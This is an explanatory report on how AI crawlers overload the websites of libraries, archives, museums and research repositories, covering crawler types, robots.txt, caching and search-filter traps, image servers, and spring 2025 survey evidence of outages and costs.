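# AI crawler traffic on libraries and archives, and the future of the knowledge commons

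## What are AI crawlers, and what is the knowledge commons they draw on?

An AI crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them for an AI system. The system may train on the copies, add them to a search index, or use them to answer someone's question. Crawlers are almost as old as the web, and search engines depend on them, but in the 2020s they became more numerous and copied more. Since late 2024, libraries, archives, museums and research repositories (online collections of papers, theses and data, usually run by universities) have reported floods of automated visits that slow their sites or knock them offline. Many blame companies that collect material for AI. Wikipedia's engineers have reported much the same.

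These sites exist to give knowledge away, but they may not be able to stay online if they let everybody in. Blocking AI crawlers risks also blocking readers, search engines and researchers' own programs.

### One request, from crawler to server and back

Suppose a university library has scanned a letter and put it online with a description. A crawler works through a list of web addresses until it comes to the letter's address, then sends the library's server (the computer that hosts the collection) a short request for the page.

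The message arrives with an IP address, the number that identifies the sender's connection to the internet. In practice the address has to work, because the server sends the page back to it. But the library can learn little from it about the person or company at the other end, and anyone with some money can rent many addresses. The message usually also contains a user agent string, a line of text in which the visiting program identifies itself, for example as a particular version of a browser or as "GPTBot". Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a report for a research group that helps museums and libraries open their collections, notes that the string is optional and that nothing verifies it.

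A user agent string can be poor evidence of who sent a request. The administrator of CGSpace, a repository of agricultural research, keeps a public work diary. CGSpace Notes' *November, 2024* (2024) records 513,743 requests from a single address in India, under the user agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser. A week later, a machine at Hetzner, a German hosting company, made 35,000 requests in one morning while posing as Googlebot, Google's search crawler. The administrator could check the Googlebot claim because Google publishes the addresses its crawlers use, but there was no such list for the Indian address. Neither entry establishes that the requests had anything to do with AI.

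When a request reaches the library, the work of answering it depends on whether somebody recently asked for the same page. If so, the visitor probably gets a ready-made copy from a cache, a store of popular pages. If not, the server has to look up the record, find the image, perhaps resize it, and put the page together, which takes far more work. People mostly request the same few pages, so the cache can often answer them. Crawlers request whatever addresses they find, popular or not, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, explained in a 2025 presentation that such requests are more likely to reach its main data centre.

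The page goes back to the crawler, which saves it, pulls out every link, adds those to its list and carries on.

Before requesting other pages, a well-behaved crawler fetches a file named robots.txt, in which the site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. To exclude a crawler from the entire site, the owner writes a line with its name, followed by "Disallow: /". Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, also supports a line that sets a pause between requests. Compliance is voluntary, and a crawler whose operator ignores the file can still fetch the pages. Administrators can block a crawler's IP addresses instead, but Anthropic warns that blocking its addresses may not work as a lasting opt-out, because a crawler that cannot reach the site cannot read robots.txt.

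### What the crawlers are for

Site owners feel differently about different uses of their pages, and the larger AI companies have mostly responded by sending a separately named program for each use. A training crawler collects material for the datasets used to train models. A search crawler builds an index so that an AI system can later find the page and link to it. A third kind of program fetches a page when a person asks a chatbot a question. The names for ChatGPT and Claude are as follows.

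| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | The owner signals that the site's material should stay out of training data |
| Search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | The site disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, except as a plain link, and may become less visible in Claude's |
| A user's question | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Claude does not fetch the page; for ChatGPT, robots.txt rules "may not apply" |

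OpenAI justifies that last exception by saying that a person started the request. That is a fair point, since nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt, but the request puts the same load on the server either way.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself. If someone tells an agent to find every letter by a certain botanist, it may search the catalogue, open each result and download the files. One instruction can thus lead to dozens of requests or more. Anthropic calls the browsers that Claude uses for such tasks Claude-Agent and treats them separately from its three crawlers.

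These categories also overlap. OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search where a site allows both. A 2026 workshop report from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, describes two common ways one crawl can serve several purposes. The AI company may have another product that uses the data, such as a search engine, or another organisation may have done the crawling. Common Crawl, whose copies of the web were used to train many open models, is the best-known example of the second.

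Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear complain in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Google's main crawler gathers pages for ordinary search and for AI features in one visit, so site owners who want to stay findable through search cannot block it. Owners can still restrict some later uses of their pages. *robots.txt for AI crawlers* (specification.website, 2026) explains that a robots.txt entry named Google-Extended keeps pages out of training for Google's Gemini models without affecting search. AI answers within Google Search have a separate setting.

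Weiss and colleagues work for Cloudflare, which has an unusually good view of crawling because it carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web, but also has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for controlling crawlers. They report that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, and mixed-purpose crawlers for over 36%. An earlier Cloudflare post put training at nearly 80% of crawling by AI bots in 2025. The 52% is probably a share of requests from all crawlers, and the 80% a share of those from AI crawlers alone. Both figures exclude any crawlers Cloudflare could not recognise. Training is evidently a large share of crawling, but the trend is less certain than the rise from 22% to 52% suggests.

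In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would all honour a single robots.txt entry as an opt-out from AI training. The entry covers only how content is used and, as specification.website points out, doesn't stop any program from fetching anything. Even if every company respected an archive's entry, a crawler could still request each of the archive's pages for a search index.

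### What libraries put online, and why machines were welcome

Libraries, archives, museums and galleries, together known as memory institutions, have spent about three decades putting their collections online. These include scanned manuscripts, photographs, newspapers, maps and recordings, along with their catalogues. Repositories add research papers and theses. Wikimedia's volunteers have built a comparable collection. Wikimedia Commons alone holds 144 million images, videos and other files, according to *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025).

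These collections are among the best sources of training data on the web. Weinberg notes that they are easy to reach, well structured for machines and often come with high-quality metadata (catalogue information such as who made an item, when, and what it depicts). People wrote most of these descriptions. The institutions provided them to help others find items, and from early on that included machines.

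Very few people start looking for an obscure thesis on the website of the university that holds it. They use a search engine or an aggregator, which collects records from many repositories so that users can search them together. Machines have therefore "always been a critical constituency for repositories", in the words of UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026). The Scholarly Kitchen's *Have You Proved You're Human Today* (2025) credits thirty years of benefit to the crawlers of Google, Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and the Internet Archive, and to long contact between library technologists and those organisations' engineers, who worked out norms for harvesting together. Search engines could index library collections, and libraries gained readers in return.

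Smaller automated visitors also matter. FromThePage, a platform for transcribing historical documents with a staff of two, fetches page images directly from libraries' systems. Aggregators crawl repositories, and AI companies' crawlers in turn crawl the aggregators. OpenAIRE's *Reflections on the COAR Annual Conference 2025* (2025) lists several aggregators among the targets, including CORE in Britain and La Referencia in Latin America. According to CORE's *Reflections from Tokyo* (2025), Petr Knoth of CORE argued against blanket blocking at the same conference and asked for shared standards and better ways to identify automated visitors.

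Under the old arrangement, scripts sometimes took sites down by accident. In February 2023, someone ran a home-made script to collect data quickly from an online library of cuneiform texts and took the whole site down. CDLI (2023), the initiative that runs the library, pointed out that it already offered an API, an interface built for programs, that could have supplied the data.

### Who pays

Grants, institutional budgets, donations and hosting fees pay for such sites, often in combination. A grant may pay to scan a collection and build its website. When the grant ends, the university or museum pays for the site from its ordinary budget. Wikimedia relies mainly on donations. Institutions without technical staff pay an outside company to host their collections. Weinberg heard from large national libraries, small community organisations and hosting platforms.

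Hardly any of this money grows with traffic. A shop can sell more when more people visit, but a repository that receives ten times the requests has a busier server and the same budget. Even donations depend on human readers, since crawlers don't respond to fundraising banners. Repositories also have little spare capacity. In 2025, CORE described British repository teams as stretched thin, with fewer staff and universities under financial pressure.

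### A commons with one part that runs out

The phrase "knowledge commons" became widely used largely because of Charlotte Hess, a librarian at Indiana University, and Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won a Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared resources. *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) uses "commons" for any resource that a group shares and that is subject to social dilemmas, in which each user does what suits them and the group ends up worse off. Examples include a family refrigerator, fisheries, the atmosphere and scientific knowledge.

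A fishery is "subtractive" because a fish that one boat catches is no longer available to others. Hess and Ostrom observe that most knowledge has traditionally been relatively nonsubtractive, and that useful knowledge does more good the more people share it. Levine, a contributor to their book, recalls that Thomas Jefferson made the same point about ideas. Digital copying extends it to documents. When a crawler copies a scanned letter, the letter remains intact for other readers and crawlers.

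In *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, Pollock accepts the comparison with traditional commons but argues that knowledge commons are also fundamentally different, because reading a thesis doesn't use it up the way overfishing depletes the sea. If this were the only consideration, the complaint against AI crawlers would be hard to understand.

Hess and Ostrom's framework covers more than texts, however. Levine lists its three components: ideas; artifacts, such as articles, maps, databases and web pages; and facilities, such as libraries, laboratories and computers. Facilities are like the fishery in that what one user takes up is unavailable to others. A server can build only so many pages at once, so a student has to wait when it is busy building pages for a crawler. Staff time is limited in the same way. The library technology organisation Lyrasis counts among the harms of aggressive harvesting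 the hours that administrators, engineers and developers spend on it instead of on the institution's mission.

The knowledge commons is best understood as knowledge shared for anyone to use, together with the people, rules and machines that keep it available. Copying does not deplete the knowledge itself, but it can deplete what keeps it available, and without that support nobody can use the knowledge.

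Hess and Ostrom name both nonsustainability and enclosure, which means fencing off what people used to share, among the threats to knowledge commons. A limit on crawling protects an archive's server, but every visitor it keeps out loses access to texts that, unlike the grass in a pasture, their visit would not have used up. Remedies such as a more efficient way to serve pages, or a separate entrance for machines, could in principle relieve the server without shutting anyone out.

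Weinberg makes a related distinction between two debates. One is about what "open" should mean now that models train on open collections, and whether their makers owe anything in return. The other is about who pays for the servers. An institution can be happy for AI companies to have its collection but unable to afford the server traffic their crawlers create.

Copying may harm an institution even when it leaves the text intact. Lyrasis worries that fewer people will visit the original site if they can read an AI summary instead. Institutions use visitor numbers, among other evidence, to show that their collections are worth funding.

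### The first alarms

Some of the institutions that answered Weinberg's survey dated their rise in bot traffic to 2021. In *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI*, Casden, Romani and colleagues (2025) describe a first wave at the University of North Carolina's libraries in spring 2024, with some of the traffic under the names of known AI crawlers. They asked around and heard that library and archive systems across the United States were under strain, while other university departments had noticed nothing. In June 2024, the conference talk *Creating a better balance* proposed standard "no-AI" licences and shared technical practices to counter harvesting that overloaded repositories.

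On November 4, 2024, Bridget Almas posted "Aggressive AI Harvesting of Digital Resources" to a discussion group that Lyrasis hosts. Weinberg counts it among the first public warnings. Almas described harvesters that made up to millions of requests a day, sometimes from more than 200 addresses at once, and that often changed their user agent strings between requests. According to a later version on Lyrasis's wiki, the harvesters often send fewer requests when a site slows down, which an attacker would have no reason to do. The wiki advises against automatically treating them as malicious, since many institutions want people to download their collections.

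A second, much larger wave reached North Carolina that same autumn. On December 2, during finals season, the library catalogue was intermittently shutting out students and staff, according to Panitch (2025) in *Library IT vs. the AI bots*. Ten days later, in *AI Discussion Series Information Gathering*, Griffith (2024) invited other communities to join the monthly talks on harvesting that users of Fedora, a widely used repository program, had been holding.

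On February 26, 2025, a member of the team at the Perseus Digital Library, a collection of Greek and Roman texts, posted on Bluesky that the site had suffered a week of denial of service from addresses belonging to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and attributed it to scraping for AI training. Weinberg told The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline* (2025) that this post, coming after Almas's, made it look as though something was happening.

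On April 1, Mueller and colleagues published Wikimedia's account of how crawlers affected its operations, which Weinberg cites for the finding that bots caused most of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic. The same month, the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR), an international association, surveyed its members. Its call for responses warned that repositories that blocked machines were also inadvertently blocking aggregators and indexing services (COAR, 2025). COAR announced the first results on April 30. Shearer and Walk (2025) published the full report, *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, on June 3, with 66 responses from repositories around the world.

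## Why does crawling strain a library or archive site?

Websites can handle crowds of people mostly because people want the same pages. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his page on English Wikipedia had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which Mueller and colleagues describe as high but manageable. Wikimedia could give most of those readers the same stored copy. Crawlers tend to request many different, obscure pages, and servers have to build nearly all of those afresh.

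### What a cache can do

When someone requests a page that the cache doesn't have, which is called a miss, the main servers build the page and the cache keeps a copy. Once the cache is full, it has to discard something to make room, commonly whatever has gone longest without a request. This works well for human visitors, because if many people opened a page an hour ago, somebody will probably open it again soon.

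When a crawler copies a whole archive, the cache fills with rarely read pages that nobody may request again for months, and it drops pages that readers do want. As a result, the site's servers have to supply both the uncached pages the crawler requests and some pages that readers would otherwise have got from the cache.

How much crawlers push readers' pages out of the cache is still uncertain. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, tested AI traffic on a prototype based on Wikimedia's architecture and found that even modest amounts made caching significantly less efficient. Wildani and Ahmad discuss the same research in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, where they compare a live part of Cloudflare's network with and without the AI crawlers that Cloudflare could identify. The crawlers clearly reduced the share of requests that the cache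 could serve, but Wildani and Ahmad call the effect "still relatively limited". Cloudflare sells caching, so it has no obvious reason to play the problem down. Its early experiments also suggest that a different rule for discarding pages could give human readers the same hit rate with or without crawlers, although the crawlers' own requests would still miss the cache.

Keeping a ready-made copy of everything would probably be too expensive for Wikimedia, according to notes from a 2025 session with its staff, *Responsible Use of Infrastructure* (2025), though nobody there had an exact figure. The text in the databases takes up only about 500 gigabytes, but it grows when the servers turn it into web pages, and volunteers keep editing it. There are also petabytes of media and several variants of each page, according to Mouzeli (2025), a Wikimedia engineer, in the talk *Fifty Shades of Caching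 and how LLMs Paint it Black*. Caches also file pages by web address, so they treat two addresses that differ by a single search option as separate pages, even when the contents are identical.

A small archive with 20,000 pages that rarely change could quite possibly store them all. Storing the pages that its software generates on request would be much harder, and library software generates a great many.

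### Wikimedia's figures

The best-known measurements come from an April 2025 Wikimedia post, in which Mueller and colleagues reported that Wikimedia's bandwidth for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed the growth largely to programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models, and hardly at all to human readers.

The steady growth leaves less room for surges. On the day Carter died, quite a few people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users until engineers rerouted the traffic. Wikimedia had built its network to handle surges of that kind, and its engineers thought this one should have caused no trouble.

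According to the post, bots made about 35% of pageviews but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, meaning requests that the cache couldn't serve and that reached the core data centres.

Suppose a site gets 1,000 pageviews, 100 of them expensive to serve. Bots make 350 of the views and 65 of the expensive ones, so about 19% of their views are expensive. People make 650 views and 35 of the expensive ones, so about 5% of theirs are. A bot's pageview is therefore about 3.4 times as likely to be expensive as a person's. The ratio would be the same for any assumed number of expensive views.

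The ratio is rough, partly because it mixes two kinds of count. The 65% covers bot traffic across all of Wikimedia's projects, which Wikimedia describes as coming through every available access point, whereas the 35% counts only pageviews. "Expensive" also refers only to where a request ended up, and nobody measured how much money or computing time each request used.

Both percentages depend on how well Wikimedia could tell bots from people. During a system migration, its engineers noticed that only a fraction of the expensive traffic ran JavaScript, the code in web pages that browsers normally execute. A crawler that drives a real browser would also run JavaScript and be counted as a person, which is one reason to read bots' 65% share of expensive traffic as a minimum. If the true share were 75%, the ratio would rise to 5.6. Bots' 35% share of pageviews may also be too low, since heise online's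 *Wikipedia* reports that Wikimedia later reclassified as bots many visits it had counted as human. If that share were really 45%, the ratio would fall to 2.3. In either case, bots would still account for a larger share of expensive traffic than of pageviews, but these figures don't show how many of the bots were collecting data for AI.

### The catalogue search trap

Unlike Wikipedia, which has a limited number of articles, a library catalogue can generate new pages almost without end. Someone who searches for "music" gets a list of results and a set of filters, which librarians call facets, for language, date, format, subject and branch library. Each click on a filter leads to a new results page with its own web address and its own filters.

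If a catalogue has ten filters, and each can be left unset or set to one of ten values, a single search term has 11 to the power of 10 possible addresses, or about 26 billion. A crawler making ten requests a second would need about 82 years to fetch them all, and each additional search term would add as many again.

A real catalogue might have fewer addresses, because many filter combinations match nothing and the software may not offer them. It might also have far more if it lets readers pick several values within one filter, or if its addresses list the filters in the order a reader clicked them. Ten filters can be clicked in 3.6 million different orders.

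Almost all of these pages only rearrange the same records, each of which has its own page that the crawler could have copied once. Google's *Managing crawling of faceted navigation URLs* explains that the addresses seem new, so crawlers typically fetch a very large number of them before they can determine that the pages are useless. Each fetch also makes the server search the database again, since the cache almost certainly has no copy.

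Filters caused excessive crawling before the AI boom, and they affect well-run crawlers too. Google's *Crawling December* (2024) called them "by far the most common source of overcrawl issues" that site owners reported to the company. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Top Crawling Challenges In 2025* (2026) reported that Gary Illyes of Google blamed filters for half of the crawling problems in 2025. Google mainly advises site owners to exclude filtered pages in robots.txt, which helps against crawlers whose operators respect the file.

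museum-digital's *Updates AI scrapers and resilience* (2025) describes two features besides filters that trap crawlers, on a platform that publishes collections for museums in Germany, Hungary, Ukraine and elsewhere. The platform's timeline pages link to ever narrower searches by date. When a search found nothing, the site also used to suggest similar terms, each linking to another search. This helped a person who had mistyped "Berlin", but it gave crawlers an endless supply of searches to run.

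### Finnish music in North Carolina

The University of North Carolina's library catalogue, which was intermittently shutting out students and staff in December 2024, is an example of a crawler trap. In all of November, it received about 15 searches that combined "Finnish" and "music", a subject far outside the library's collecting strengths. On December 4 alone, it received 11,329 such searches from thousands of internet addresses.

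Jason Casden, who heads the library's software development, told Panitch that a person might apply up to half a dozen filters. Of the 648,861 requests on December 4, Casden and colleagues counted 140,104, over a fifth, with 15 or more filters. Some had 25. For days the visitors kept requesting the same catalogue records by different routes. The engineers suspect somebody was collecting AI training data, though they couldn't prove it.

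An average of 648,861 requests a day, or seven or eight a second, can overwhelm a university library if each request takes a long time to answer. The number of requests in progress at any moment is the number arriving each second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. For illustration, if every reply takes a fifth of a second, the server is handling one or two requests at once. If heavily filtered searches raise the time to 20 seconds, it is handling about 150. The library normally has about 100 simultaneous searches during heavy use, but in December it logged 500 or more.

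Delays also cause further delays. When the server is busy, every search slows down, including simple ones, so more requests pile up in the queue. Visitors whose requests fail try again, adding still more requests. Casden and colleagues call this a vicious cycle. Staff saw the error message "This website is under heavy load (queue full)."

The library first added server resources and tuned the software, but the traffic used up the new capacity. Libraries that rented computing power from cloud companies could add many more servers, but Casden and colleagues write that these libraries eventually reported similar trouble and worried about the fees. Extra capacity helps when the amount of work is fixed, but a crawler in a search trap can keep requesting pages indefinitely.

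### Pictures cut to order

Images cause a similar problem. A detailed scan of an old map can take a long time to download, and most readers want to see only one part of it. Many museums and libraries therefore follow a standard from the International Image Interoperability Framework (IIIF). Under its *Image API 3.0*, the web address specifies which rectangle of the scan to send, at what size and rotation, in colour or grey, and in which file format. The server can crop, scale and convert the image when it receives the request.

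This is convenient for scholars, who can link to a single initial in a manuscript, but it also gives each picture a huge number of addresses. A scan 10,000 pixels square contains about 2.5 quadrillion possible rectangles, each available in multiple sizes and formats. No crawler will request them all, but it can strain a server without doing so. Weinberg heard from institutions that bots try to download every version of each image on a page. A crawler that uses a real browser may also set off the zoom viewer, which requests several pieces of the image as soon as the page opens.

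On museum-digital, opening an image page triggered three requests for different regions of the image, and each zoom added more. By December 2025, the platform was often receiving 500 to 700 requests a second, compared with 10 to 30 a second a year earlier, not counting files the server sends without processing. It had its most unstable week in about four years. In response, museum-digital changed its standard image page to send the full picture once and let the visitor's browser handle zooming.

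That bad week began with a major software upgrade, so crawlers weren't the only cause. Some of the faults went away only when the platform's developer reinstalled the program that processes images. But the server went down again on December 26, and the fix that followed points more clearly to the load from serving images. museum-digital's *Trimming* reports that each process serving images could take up to 80 megabytes of memory, compared with 5 for anything else on the public site. The developer capped the image service at ten requests a minute per visitor and limited it to a single process for each of the platform's sites. After that the system ran "as smoothly as if AI scraping had never become an issue", but the zoom viewer more or less stopped working.

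The IIIF standard also allows an institution to cut the pieces in advance and store them as ordinary files, so the server does very little work for each request. This takes more storage, and readers can no longer request any rectangle they like.

### How a burst unfolds

Crawlers often arrive in swarms. One chart in Weinberg's report shows the load on a single server over an hour. Its processor was running below 25% at the start, but shortly before 12:20 bot traffic pushed it to 100%, and the staff decided to reboot the server a few minutes later. The reboot did not help, because the server had no fault and the bots were still sending requests. When the server came back at about 12:37, its processor went straight to 100% again. By 12:55 the bots had gone and the load was back to normal.

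Another chart covers eight months at a collection that normally has about 500 visits a day. Roughly once a month, the number jumps to nine or ten thousand, which the institution attributes to bots building a training dataset. These visits come in bursts, and each can involve much more work for the server than a human visit. If 10,000 visits were spread evenly over a day, there would be about one every nine seconds, which even a modest server ought to handle. Weinberg's respondents say that a person typically looks at an object for six to eight seconds, then clicks on one link or leaves. A bot follows every link at once. The chart counts only visits, so it doesn't show whether the site went down each time.

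A swarm of crawlers looks much like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which somebody deliberately floods a server from many machines to keep real visitors out. At North Carolina, hundreds of thousands of addresses each made about ten requests a minute for a few minutes, and none would have attracted attention alone. When the library's staff wondered whether this counted as an attack, a colleague from the university's security office told them that "authorial intent does not matter".

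Intent affects how a crawler-caused outage ends, because a crawler's operator, unlike an attacker, gains nothing from the outage. Weinberg attributes the disruption to indifference rather than malice, and one respondent told him, "If they wanted us dead, we'd be dead." Another estimated that its collection had one such incident every day, lasting about three minutes. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's interview with Weinberg, servers can go back to normal once the swarm of crawlers moves on. But the recovery may be brief if another swarm soon follows, and some respondents worried that the bursts were becoming continuous.

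### Why small sites fail first

The same swarm of crawlers can take down one site and pass unnoticed at another, depending on how much spare capacity each has. A server that goes from 20% to 40% of its capacity for a few hours works as well as before, but at 90% or 100%, requests start to queue and readers notice immediately. Ten thousand extra visits in a day may not show on a large collection's traffic graph, but they are a twentyfold increase for a collection that usually gets 500.

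This also explains why so many institutions had no warning. Many of them count visitors with Google Analytics, which is designed to exclude bots. A first swarm that raised the load from 15% to 35% would have caused no complaints and would not have appeared in the visitor numbers, so the institution would have found out only when a bigger swarm came.

Averages can also hide weak spots. One of Weinberg's respondents had a semi-private archive that normally received a handful of visitors a day. Bots found it and immediately overwhelmed it, although other parts of the same system could handle similar traffic. At museum-digital, the public website and the museum staff's cataloguing software used to share a pool of processes, so crawlers that tied up the public pages could also keep curators from working. The developer has since separated the two.

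Large institutions have trouble too. Wikimedia employs around 40 reliability engineers, and its staff still describe dealing with bots as "like playing whac-a-mole". The University of Maryland Libraries warn on a conference poster that library technology teams tend to be lean even at big research universities, and that "it doesn't take much to put our systems and people underwater". They cite an incident involving roughly 4,000 unique visitors.

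Large institutions do have more to fall back on. North Carolina's catalogue never went down completely, which the library credits to backup systems its staff had built over decades. Even so, stopping the first surge of crawler traffic took at least seven people almost a week, and many small museums and archives have fewer than seven staff.

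## How many institutions are affected, and what does it cost them?

Nobody has a full count of the libraries, archives and museums that crawlers have slowed down or taken offline. The best substitutes are three surveys that different groups ran within about six weeks of each other in spring 2025. Most of the institutions that replied had seen a rise in bots or were fighting them, but it is hard to estimate from their replies how many other institutions were in the same position.

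### Forty-three replies

In April 2025, Weinberg and the GLAM-E Lab, the research group that published his report, sent a short questionnaire to mailing lists for people who work with digital collections. Forty-three institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania answered. Weinberg invited all of them to talk further, then held nine live interviews and eight by email.

Of the 43 institutions, 39 had noticed more traffic in recent years. Two weren't sure, and two gave unclear answers. Twenty-seven of the 39 attributed the increase at least partly to bots, and seven thought bots might be the cause. Three thought bots weren't the cause, and two didn't know how to measure it. Thirty-two of the 43 were taking steps to keep bots out.

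The questionnaire covered "bot traffic" in general, but Weinberg writes in his summary that the 27 institutions blamed bots collecting AI training data. His interviews give that reading some support, but an institution troubled by a search engine's crawler could have given the same answer. The questionnaire also had no question about whether a site had slowed down or gone offline, so it provides no percentage for outages. Weinberg learned of the outages he reports from respondents' comments and interviews.

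Weinberg warns that his results almost certainly reflect "a strong response bias", since people with bot trouble are more likely to answer a questionnaire about bots. He tried to reduce this by also inviting replies from institutions that had noticed no bot trouble. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate can't be calculated.

Even some respondents who had found bots on their sites suffered no real harm. Seven institutions were taking no measures. One had seen a single swarm in five months, and others had just finished an upgrade that left them with spare capacity. Some collections run on systems so fragile that they crashed regularly before the bots came, so it is hard to know how many of their later crashes crawlers caused.

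### Sixty-six repositories

COAR surveyed its members the same month. Shearer and Walk received 66 responses: 22 from Canada and the United States, 22 from Europe, nine from Latin America, six from Asia, four from Australasia, two from Africa and one of unknown origin. Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories* reports that over 90% of respondents encountered AI bots regularly, often more than once a week.

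Outages were somewhat less common than visits from bots. Raskinet's slides from the University of Liège, *Impact des crawlers IA sur les archives ouvertes*, cite the full COAR report as finding that 80% of respondents, or about 53 repositories, had suffered repeated interruptions of service. This figure is easy to confuse with the share that encountered aggressive bots, which Knowledgespeak gives as over 90%. Amell (2025), writing for a Canadian observatory of open scholarship policy, says instead that over 90% "experienced problems" with them. If Raskinet's figure is right, roughly one repository in ten had regular visits from bots but no repeated interruptions, which is consistent with what Weinberg heard.

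There is no comparable percentage for staff time. Knowledgespeak's *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories* describes the time and resources that repositories spent on the problem only as "significant".

COAR's respondents also selected themselves, and managers whose sites had never had a problem had little reason to reply. COAR told members in the invitation that some bots were aggressive enough to "cause service disruptions and outages in repositories", which gave managers whose sites had crashed for unknown reasons a likely explanation.

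Librarians at the University of North Carolina ran an informal survey in late March. Casden and colleagues report that 65% of respondents were fighting bot traffic or had degraded services. About a third worked outside academic libraries, and a quarter were outside the United States. Casden and colleagues don't report how many people answered.

In both April surveys, about three quarters of respondents were taking measures against bots (74.4% in Weinberg's and 75.5% in COAR's). The similar figures are weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because the surveys reached closely related professional groups at almost the same time. A university library whose repository was badly hit by bots could have answered all three surveys.

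Even so, self-selection would have to be extreme for the problem to be rare. Suppose repositories with repeated interruptions were five times as likely to answer COAR as the others. The replies from 53 affected and 13 unaffected repositories would then imply that about 45% of the membership was affected. The same assumption would reduce Weinberg's figure from 27 out of 43 to about a quarter. The factor of five is invented, but it seems a generous allowance for self-selection.

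### Blaming the right bot

Respondents had to judge for themselves what was behind their traffic, which Weinberg calls "more art than science". Some relied on Cloudflare's counts, while others doubted them because Cloudflare was also selling them protection from bots. One collection failed when AI crawlers and search engine crawlers arrived together, and its staff couldn't decide which to blame. Search crawlers had gone from visiting that site once or twice a month to almost daily.

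Few institutions had records from before the trouble started, so most couldn't make a comparison. One respondent had proposed better monitoring of bots the previous year, but the institution's leaders decided it wasn't worth the money. Another said that until recently nobody had asked how much of the traffic was bots.

Evidence that AI organisations are behind disruptive bots is often suggestive but not conclusive. James MacGregor of the Canadian Research Knowledge Network, which looks after 65 million images of Canadian historical documents, told Amell about a bot that briefly interrupted access to the Internet Archive worldwide in 2023. The bot was trying to copy, in bulk, text that software had extracted from scanned pages. Somebody collecting AI training data would probably do that, but the Archive never explicitly linked the bot to an AI organisation.

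The surveys are therefore good evidence that automated traffic was disrupting dozens of institutions on several continents by spring 2025, but weaker evidence of how much of that traffic came from AI companies.

### Outages and the people who fix them

McGill University in Montreal had some of the most frequent outages that any library has described. According to McGill Libraries' *Keeping McGill’s digital collections running smoothly*, occasional slowdowns began in early 2024 and grew into several outages a day. The problems affected the repository of theses and open access papers and the site for archival collections. A library developer recalled that the repository "used to crash every hour (sometimes every 30 minutes!)".

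In May 2025, the university's IT department proposed putting a content delivery network (servers around the world that hold cached copies of pages) in front of both sites. The crashes stopped. McGill blames AI crawlers for the traffic but doesn't explain how its staff identified them.

Very little traffic can cause an outage. On April 15, 2025, the administrator of a research data repository asked other users of the same software for help. In *Aggressive crawler bots*, Yuyun W (2025) wrote that staff had restarted the system and paused it for two hours, but the crawler came back and overloaded it again. They had recorded 1,535 requests in ten minutes, or between two and three a second. Yuyun W thought the visitors "might be AI crawlers".

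Crawler traffic also affects readers. Kate Dohe, who directs digital programs at the University of Maryland Libraries, describes people who can't do their research because pages time out. Dohe (2025), in *Attack of the Bots! AI Harvesters and Libraries*, adds that service desk staff then receive more complaints, which they have to investigate. Readers who give up without complaining leave no record, and nobody can count them while a site is offline.

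Almost all of Weinberg's respondents were spending more staff time on bots, including responding to incidents, planning for future ones and improving their traffic statistics. At Maryland the work often falls outside normal hours. At North Carolina, at least seven people needed almost a week to stop the first surge, which amounted to as much as seven working weeks for one person. The team had to start again whenever crawlers found a way around its latest fix.

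Dealing with crawlers also keeps staff from other work. One respondent said that leaders aren't usually excited when the technology team wants to rebuild something the institution already has instead of making something new. Another said that giving bots a better experience didn't feel like the best use of limited resources.

### Servers, services and fees

Few institutions have published what they pay. Dohe puts Maryland's bill for bot-specific services at "thousands each year". North Carolina licensed a commercial firewall for a year. When crawlers began getting through it, the vendor offered an add-on for detecting bots. The library couldn't afford the add-on, which would have more than doubled the price, so it turned to a free service.

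One company that hosts collections told Weinberg that it had raised its fees by 10% to cover the extra traffic. All its customers therefore share the cost, including any whose sites crawlers have not visited.

Other institutions had almost no extra costs. Some already subscribed to a protection service and only had to turn on more of its features. Others belonged to large consortia whose systems were barely affected by the extra traffic. Staff at a collection hosted on Amazon's cloud service said they were in effect paying Amazon to deal with Amazon, because they had bought its bot protection to stop bots coming from its cloud.

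Much of the spending is also hard to attribute to crawlers. Several institutions responded by speeding up improvements they had already planned. If bots lead an archive to replace its servers in 2025 instead of 2027, they have cost it something, but less than the full price of the servers.

### A million visits, or 125,000

Bots can distort an institution's statistics even when they don't harm its website. One collection's initial report for March 2025 showed a million visits, well above its usual level. After staff filtered out suspected bot traffic, 125,000 remained.

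Several of Weinberg's respondents had attributed rising traffic to growing public interest, sometimes for months or years, before they realised that much of the growth was the beginning of a bot swarm. Human traffic was often growing too, because the institutions were working to attract visitors, but more slowly than they had believed. Many bots present themselves as desktop browsers, so at some collections readers appeared to be switching back from phones to desktop computers.

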